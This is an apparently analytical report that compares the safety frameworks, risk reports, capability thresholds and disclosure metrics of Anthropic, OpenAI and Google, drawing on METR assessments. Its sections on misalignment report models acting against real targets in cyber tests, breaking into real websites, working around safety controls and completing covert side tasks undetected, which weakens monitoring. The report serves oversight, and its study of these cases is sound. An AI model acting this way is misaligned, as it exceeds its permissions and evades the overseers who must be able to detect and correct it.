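A developer must first choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets five conditions for tracking a danger closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, it must go beyond what people could do with earlier tools, and it must be either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

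| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | No rating of its own | Covered | Covered |
| Models acting against their developer's intentions | Covered | Under research, without thresholds | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | No rating of its own | Only in its legal framework, without tiers | Covered |

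Cyberattacks are the most surprising gap. The security blog ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report has no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber risk, although the subject influenced more of the changes than any other. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but finds the omission odd.

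Tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5 showed a large gain in offensive cyber skill, so Anthropic limited that model to invited users and released the same model to the public with broader filters, as Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold that would have let readers predict this. The same ability in an OpenAI model would lead to a formal finding, as it did with Astra.

### Capability thresholds and legal tiers

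OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. For biological and chemical threats, a model is High if it gives people with only basic technical training real help in making known threats. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human involvement. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

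OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for legal reasons. The European Union's code of practice calls for measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The code also names four risks that developers must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is why the Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track it.

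California's law sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chemical attack that killed 200 people with expert help from a model would far exceed California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for weapons of mass destruction if it could help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also has Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that it monitors below the critical levels. These give readers some information about a model's progress before it becomes dangerous enough for the strictest rules.

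Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new weapons, and it rewrote the threshold for new weapons between its two Risk Reports. Constantin reports that this threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Some of those models might therefore have met the old threshold.

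The new wording may be justified, since almost any capable model gives a scientist some help. Mowshowitz called substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He also objected to relaxing a threshold when a model is close to it, because a threshold is meant to settle the response in advance.

### Biological weapons from threat model to residual risk

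A reader can follow one danger through all the stages of a developer's process. The table does this for biological weapons.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse a model | Groups with few resources for known weapons, and well-resourced ones for new weapons | Novices for known threats, and experts for new ones | People with low to medium resources |
| Tests | Realistic biology tasks, trials of how much AI helps people, comparisons with experts | Questions on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and tests by outside specialists | Knowledge questions, and open-ended tests that specialists assess |
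| Threshold decision | Below the revised threshold for new weapons in August 2026 | First treated a model as High in July 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level in November 2025 |
| Safeguards | Filters that block dangerous requests, and limits on who can use some models | Training to refuse, automated monitoring, account bans | Training to refuse, filters and monitoring |
| Residual risk | A rating in words for the company's models | A judgement on whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | A judgement on whether the risk is acceptable |

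In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A threshold decision can reflect doubt about a model or a clear test result, and a good disclosure explains which.

Google DeepMind's safety reports on individual models compare the results for each danger with the company's thresholds. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information about weapons, but that its answers were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to make people who might use them significantly more dangerous. The report on Gemini 4 Argon is a newer example.

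Anthropic's August report contains the most detailed estimate of how likely a disaster is. According to Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic divides the danger from new weapons into three events:

- A well-resourced group tries to make one. Anthropic puts the chance at 1–10% for each group.
- The attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, with a chance of 1–10%.
- Someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident, with a chance of 5–20% per decade.

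For one group, multiplying the highest figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, and multiplying the lowest gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate overall and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. These are ten times the corresponding figures for one group, so both would fit a world with about ten such groups.

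Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its high estimate works out to a 0.2% yearly chance of an event at least ten times as bad, so the expected damage would be at least twice as large. These figures appear to cover the total risk from new weapons, but Anthropic rates the risk from its own models only in words.

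Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, given the history of such accidents. The total would also rise if many more states or large terrorist organisations were able to try.

Examples of blocked requests can show that safeguards work at least some of the time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes a case from the company's September report on misuse. Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. One such case does not show how well the safeguard works, because we can't tell from it how many other requests succeeded.

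### What the August 2026 Risk Report covers

Anthropic's August Risk Report, published on 14 August, has 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July, with some later additions. Its three threat models, or accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rates known and new weapons separately, so the report gives four ratings.

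The Risk Report covers Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model that outsiders might not otherwise have known about. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and other work. Constantin notes that it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

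The August ratings below follow the accounts by Mowshowitz and ai.rud.is.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, called sabotage in February | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low but not negligible |
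| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The risk labels are hard to follow even for careful readers. ai.rud.is lists the rating for automated research as unchanged at "low", but it was "very low" in February. Mowshowitz found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and would have been inclined to call the misalignment risk medium.

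### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's threat model for misalignment covers deliberate harm by a model but not honest mistakes. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, including weakening safety research, corrupting the training data of later models and undermining decisions in major governments.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic set out this threat model more formally than the other two. The company splits the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. In symbols, the total risk R is the sum of three products:

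R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Here p is the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, h is the harm expected if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If p is 1%, h is $50 billion and u is 20% for one kind, it adds 0.01 × $50 billion × 0.2 = $100 million to the expected harm. If u were 80%, it would add $400 million.

Anthropic describes these quantities in words instead of numbers. It argues that unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, because its tests and its experience with earlier models would probably have revealed it. It is less confident about misalignment that depends on the situation. Both arguments rely heavily on the claim that its models are bad at "covert" action, such as planning something harmful without leaving signs in their written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its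 other claims would fail if this one were false.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can supply its values. He objects more sharply to one part, Anthropic's view that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown misalignment that appears across many situations. If such misalignment existed, he argues, the company's tests would already have missed it, giving reason to doubt that its other safeguards would catch it.

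Some disclosures later in the report weaken the evidence for the argument. In recent models, between 0.2% and 5.1% of the training examples of one type accidentally let a model's written reasoning affect its reward. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but is less useful for monitoring. Anthropic also found that it had again trained models on transcripts of AI deceiving its developers, because filters meant to remove them had not worked for several generations of models.

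### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic raised the rating because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute had run one challenge 122 times on several models in late July. It had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on their own. ai.rud.is reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

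These tests took place after the report's cut-off date of 15 July, so Anthropic could have left them for the next report. It took them into account anyway, but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The higher rating therefore reflects greater uncertainty, while the argument stayed mostly the same. Constantin reports that senior people at the company disagreed about the change.

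The incidents also matter for the claim that Anthropic would notice a badly behaved model. Mowshowitz points to earlier tests in which Anthropic's models mistakenly had internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

### The gap in the biology classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that filter out help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors' screening was weak. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the record of anything they would have flagged, which helps explain why the gap lasted so long.

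Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. Constantin gives the results:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards | 378 |
| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it thinks serious help with a weapon would take many exchanges over weeks.

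This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on one model's ability to spot the dangerous conversations among 133 million exchanges. Anthropic was more worried that the gap implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in the rest of its systems.

Anthropic later corrected its February report, which had left out the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Few companies publish such corrections, and Constantin knew of no comparable disclosure by a competitor. A reader can't tell from this whether competitors have better safeguards or have published less.

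A smaller incident also involved contractors. In April, Anthropic learned that a few of them had gained unauthorised access to its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. The company ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out and reported that nobody had taken the model itself or reached customer data.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring from the public report so that they would not appear in search results or the training data of future models. It also withheld caveats about six of the ten security measures it lists for protecting its models from theft. These details are worth keeping private because they could help an attacker or a misaligned model.

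Other redactions are harder to assess. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review a draft of the misalignment section. The review described the section as candid and largely faithful to the evidence, but criticised the company for removing a whole incident that was among the most informative about alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published a more general version, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

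A model that reviews a report on its own safety has an obvious conflict of interest, which is acknowledged in the review. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing criticism it could have left out. Williams and Freund had written more generally in the spring that the Risk Reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

Redaction also affected what the public learned about automated research. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

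METR saw both versions and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. METR studied research speed separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for that study, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

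### A detailed answer with weak evidence

A company can explain its assessment in detail and still assess the risk badly. The clearest example is METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had few participants, too few answer options and poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people tend to answer similar surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The wider argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

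METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. This matters for later reports because a poor method that gives the right answer for one model may give the wrong one for a more capable model.

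Anthropic's reply is known mainly through METR, which published an updated review alongside the original and expected the company to revise the public report along the same lines. The August report also included a new test based on research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would diagnose about 85% of these problems, and Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. The test is more specific than a survey and partly makes up for the company's older tests, which had become too easy.

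### Twelve frameworks scored against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. It supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

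The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company had the best rules on audits and another the best rules on filters, the ceiling would combine the two. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 51%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, meaning safeguards | 21% | 54% |
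| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The low ceiling for analysis suggests that companies can't solve this problem just by copying one another. No company scored even 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Anthropic's 2026 ratings have the same weakness.

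Most companies also scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers they did not already know about. Looking for unknown problems matters even when the danger is familiar, as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers shows. The company had a threat model, tests and filters for biological weapons, but had not asked whether the filters ran everywhere.

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do. They acknowledge that this kind of scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their results also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. Anthropic's Risk Reports might raise its score for analysis, but it has also dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, which might lower its score elsewhere.

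California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises only to act "as appropriate", it is difficult to show that it broke its promise.

### The missing link to company-wide risk management

The TCFD's third risk management item covers how a company compares different kinds of risk, as the flour company does with its single register. An AI developer could explain whether a "low" risk of helping with a biological weapon ranks above or below a likely data breach, and who decides which gets more staff.

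None of the three safety frameworks explains how managers weigh catastrophic AI risk against ordinary business risks. Anthropic's comes closest, because it gives the Responsible Scaling Officer duties involving contracts and resources. Anthropic's S-1 lists both kinds of risk for investors without explaining how managers weigh them.

Alphabet seemed the most likely exception, since it is a large listed company with long-established controls. Since 2023, US rules have required listed companies to state in their annual reports whether they have built cybersecurity into their overall risk management. Alphabet reports that it manages cybersecurity threats as part of its broader risk management system. That is almost exactly what the TCFD asks for, but it concerns attacks on Alphabet, not the harm Gemini could do to others. The annual report appears to have no similar statement about the Frontier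 Safety Framework.

No equivalent US rule exists for AI risk, so the difference probably reflects legal requirements more than secrecy. The link could be useful because companies routinely check suppliers' staff as part of risk management, and Anthropic's classifiers were off on the platforms that its suppliers' staff used. A shared process might have led someone to ask about those platforms before the February report.

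### Coverage grades for risk management

The grades are the same with and without the companies' securities filings.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (a): How does the company identify and assess severe risks? | Full | Full | Full |
| Risk management (b): How does it reduce and control those risks? | Full | Full | Partial |
| Risk management (c): How do these processes fit into its overall risk management? | Empty | Empty | Empty |

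These grades measure only disclosure. The twelve-framework study compared the frameworks with demanding practices in other industries, and its top score was 34%, so the full grades here may seem generous by comparison. Anthropic gets a full grade for its safeguards, even though one was off for eleven months, because it disclosed the failure and its scale.

OpenAI's grades are based on its Preparedness Framework, system cards and posts about Astra, and they could change when OpenAI replaces the framework. Google gets a partial grade because it doesn't choose some safeguards until a model has reached a critical level. Its reports on individual models give some of the missing detail, but readers can't find out in advance which protections Google would require.

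## Metrics and whether they can be compared

The TCFD's first two items on metrics and targets cover the measures a company uses to assess climate-related risks and opportunities, and its greenhouse gas emissions. Investors can use them to see whether a company's exposure to climate risk is growing and whether a competitor's is larger. AI developers publish hundreds of numbers about their models, but readers can rarely compare or add numbers from different companies.

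### Five kinds of number

The numbers in system cards and risk reports fall into five groups. The examples here all come from Anthropic. The behaviour rate is from its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The others are from the August Risk Report.

| Kind of number | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
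| Capability score | How well a model does on a test | Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of a set of past research problems |
| Behaviour rate | How often a model does something unwanted | Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses |
| Safeguard performance | How much a protection covers or stops | Biology filters were off for about 133 million exchanges |
| Incident count | How many times something went wrong | Models acted against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs |
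| Help with research | How much AI speeds up AI development | A speed-up of less than a factor of two |

An incident count means little without the number of attempts and the conditions. The UK testers recorded incidents in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In the earlier tests that Mowshowitz mentions, models broke into real websites three times in 141,006 runs, or about once in 47,000. The UK rate is nearly 4,000 times as high, but the UK testers had removed the normal safeguards.

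Behaviour rates have a different weakness, which is that they include only what the monitoring catches. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The rate could therefore fall from one model to the next because the newer model behaves better or because it is better at hiding what it does.

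The September rate also predates Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model.

### Automated research at three developers

All three developers test whether their models could automate AI research, so this is a good place to look for a common measure. The table shows one test from each. OpenAI's comes from its 2025 system cards and Google's from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. Either company may have added newer tests since.

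| Developer | Task | Unit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Diagnose research problems that its staff had already solved | Share diagnosed | About 85%, its estimate for a model that could replace its researchers |
| OpenAI | Solve 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day | Share solved | OpenAI's own teams, which solved them all |
| Google | Complete research engineering tasks, such as making training code run faster | Score relative to a human solution | 1, the score of an expert's reference solution |

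Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 on Google's test, which is better than the human solution, but Google still placed it below its alert threshold. Anthropic's Model 2 scored 62.8%, well short of 85%. These results don't show that only Google's model has overtaken human researchers, because the tests involve different kinds of work. Google's tasks have a clear score to improve, whereas Anthropic's require a model to work out what went wrong in a real project. The same model could easily beat people on Google's tasks and lose to them on Anthropic's.

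The thresholds differ too. Anthropic's is a doubling of progress, and Cotra explains that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI could pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

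Even measures from a single company can give different results. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index, the AECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Model 2's lead is much larger on the research problems, at 62.8% to 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5 on that test, with 54.8%.

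One outside assessor using the same method at every company would remove some of these differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot covered the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. It did not cover the speed of research, but a similar exercise could cover both.

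### When a test stops registering improvement

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer show how much they differ in ability. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99, the successor could be slightly better or far better.

Saturation has already affected a threshold decision. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and it scored in the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

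Outside evaluators have the same problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1. The information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

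METR (2026) used similar evidence for the next model, Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the text of both summaries before METR approved them.

Interviews and questionnaires don't saturate, but they depend on how candid and well informed the company's staff are. Their results are also harder to compare than test scores, since "much more useful than the last model" may mean different things at Anthropic and Google.

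The other replacement is harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results on 20 November. METR is known for a chart of "time horizons", which rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. On the original chart, that length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement.

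In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tests, but someone has to decide whether an evaluation is useful, so the results are slower to produce and more subjective than an automatic score.

### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

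When tests are saturated, another option is to measure how fast a company's research is moving. METR tried this at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

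METR compared how fast AECI scores had grown since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025. If, for example, scores had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, the speed-up would be 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
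| AECI scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

An outsider could not have reached the main estimate from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models are also consistent with a single jump at the Mythos models and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

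METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

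The public numbers alone support a weaker claim than METR's headline. They suggest that Anthropic sped up, but the range starts at 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. METR's confidence in a figure near two depends heavily on evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how much Anthropic sped up.

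METR disclosed limits on its independence. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

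On the same day, METR published its review, which found that the August Risk Report understated the acceleration. METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The latter could also describe a speed-up of 1.2, to which a reader would react very differently.

### One speed-up in several units

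"Twice as fast" can refer to a model's overall progress, the researchers' work or the amount of code they write. These speedups can differ by a factor of five or more at the same company in the same month.

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled overall progress:

1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve about 2–3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
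2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 2² to 3², or about 4–9, times as fast.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. After several months of this, the necessary figure might be about 10.

Cotra considers the result very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic staff have informally reported. The result depends on a simple model in which extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If experiments were a stricter bottleneck, the same doubling would require much more labour.

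Lines of code are an even less direct measure of overall progress. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research, a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes that half eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.5625 of a day, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as productive. Some of the extra code may also be for ideas that nobody would have thought worth testing before.

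A company could describe the same change with a figure of 2, 8 or 12. Disclosures are comparable only if they specify what has sped up and from what baseline date.

### Why emissions have no AI counterpart

A company calculates most of its greenhouse gas emissions with one formula:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Companies calculate emissions by multiplying an activity, such as litres of diesel burned, by an emission factor, which is the gas released per unit. If the flour company's lorries burn 1 million litres a year and each litre releases 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, they emit 2,700 tonnes. Companies convert other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

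A tonne of carbon dioxide from a flour mill has the same effect on the climate as a tonne from an airline. Investors can therefore add up emissions across the companies in a fund, and governments can add them up across a country, as long as they don't count the same tonne twice.

AI developers have no such unit for the harm their models might do. (Their data centres emit greenhouse gases, but that belongs in a climate report.) The nearest analogue is the number of harmful answers:

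harmful answers = conversations × harmful answers per conversation

If a developer's model has one billion conversations a week and gives one harmful answer per ten million conversations, it gives 100 harmful answers a week. A system card may include only the rate, without the number of conversations needed to calculate this total.

The rate alone can put two companies in the wrong order:

| Invented developer | Conversations a week | Rate of harmful answers | Harmful answers a week |
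|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| B | 20 million | 1 in 1 million | 20 |

Developer B's model is ten times as likely to give a harmful answer, but developer A's model gives five times as many harmful answers in total. A customer choosing a model would want the rate, and a regulator concerned with total harm would want the total in the last column.

The summary of Anthropic's system card also leaves out the number of responses monitored, reporting only that a model worked around safety controls in less than 0.01% of them. That would mean fewer than 100 cases in one million responses, or fewer than 100,000 in one billion.

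Publishing the volume would help, but companies' totals still could not be meaningfully added together. One developer might count insulting replies as harmful, while another might count only instructions for violence. Even with a shared definition, adding 100 pieces of bad medical advice to 100 working cyberattacks would not produce a useful total.

Failure rates from tests are also a poor guide to real use, because a model's failure rate depends on who is asking, and testers often use requests designed to break its safeguards. Multiplying a failure rate from those tests by all of a company's ordinary traffic would greatly exaggerate the harm. Fuel emissions are easier to scale up, since a litre of diesel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide in a laboratory as in a lorry.

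### Severe and rare harms

Safety frameworks mainly concern disasters that have not happened, and even the simple sum doesn't work for these because nobody can observe their rate. A standard statistical rule is that if an event happens zero times in N independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

Even if one billion conversations passed without leading to a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as three in a billion. At a billion conversations a week, that would mean as many as three catastrophes a week. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would therefore not be enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

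The trials aren't independent either. If someone posts a way around a model's filters online, thousands of people may use it the same day, so last month's rate would be a poor guide to this month's. A new model can also change the rate suddenly, whereas the emissions from burning a litre of diesel stay much the same from year to year.

Most of the harm may come from a single event. If 100 harmful answers a week include 99 recipes for a stink bomb and one for a pandemic virus, the total doesn't show that one answer is far more dangerous than the rest. Whether that answer kills anyone depends on the person's skill, equipment and luck, which the developer can't observe. If two developers' models helped the same attacker, they would also have to decide how many of the deaths to attribute to each model.

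Developers can use estimates in place of observed rates, as Anthropic did in its calculation for new biological weapons. But the inputs to that calculation are judgements with wide ranges, and its highest and lowest results for one group differed by a factor of 400. An emissions figure with that much uncertainty would be useless for comparing companies, but an estimate of catastrophic risk can still be informative because even its low end may justify expensive precautions.

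### Coverage grades for metrics

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics and targets (a): Which measures does the company use to assess severe risks? | Full | Full | Full |
| Metrics and targets (b): How much harm or residual risk comes from its own use of its models, and how much from use by others? | Partial | Empty | Empty |

The first question covers only which measures a company uses, and all three developers name tests and publish results. None would get a full grade for comparability. Anthropic's grade is the most debatable, because METR's assessment revealed that the company has important unpublished measures. Lowering the grade for that would penalise Anthropic for allowing an outside assessment, since OpenAI and Google may have unpublished measures too.

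Anthropic partly answers the second question in its August Risk Report, judging that a catastrophe caused by misalignment is more likely to come from internal use of its models than from external use, but it gives no figures. OpenAI and Google both recognise that internal use carries risk, but neither appears to have published even a qualitative estimate of how the risk divides between the two.

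## Targets and progress against them

The TCFD's last item covers a company's targets and its performance against them. The TCFD advises companies to state the base year from which they measure progress, the period the target covers and the indicator they use.

The flour company's target, a 40% cut in tonnes of its own emissions between 2020 and 2030, passes all three tests. The company had made a 22% cut by 2025, so a reader can work out that it was 22 ÷ 40 = 55% of the way to its target in half the time. If the target had no stated base year, the company could later pick a year of unusually high emissions and claim a bigger cut.

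### Why a capability threshold is not a target

A target falls due on a set date, whatever the models can do by then, whereas a capability threshold has no date. A rule to add a safeguard once a model can do something dangerous may not apply for years, and until it does, the company cannot be late in meeting it.

A safety measure can have a deadline and also be tied to what a model can do. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set deadlines for four of the measures planned in its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that automate AI research, including security projects and logging. It expected to finish most of the work by the time such models arrived.

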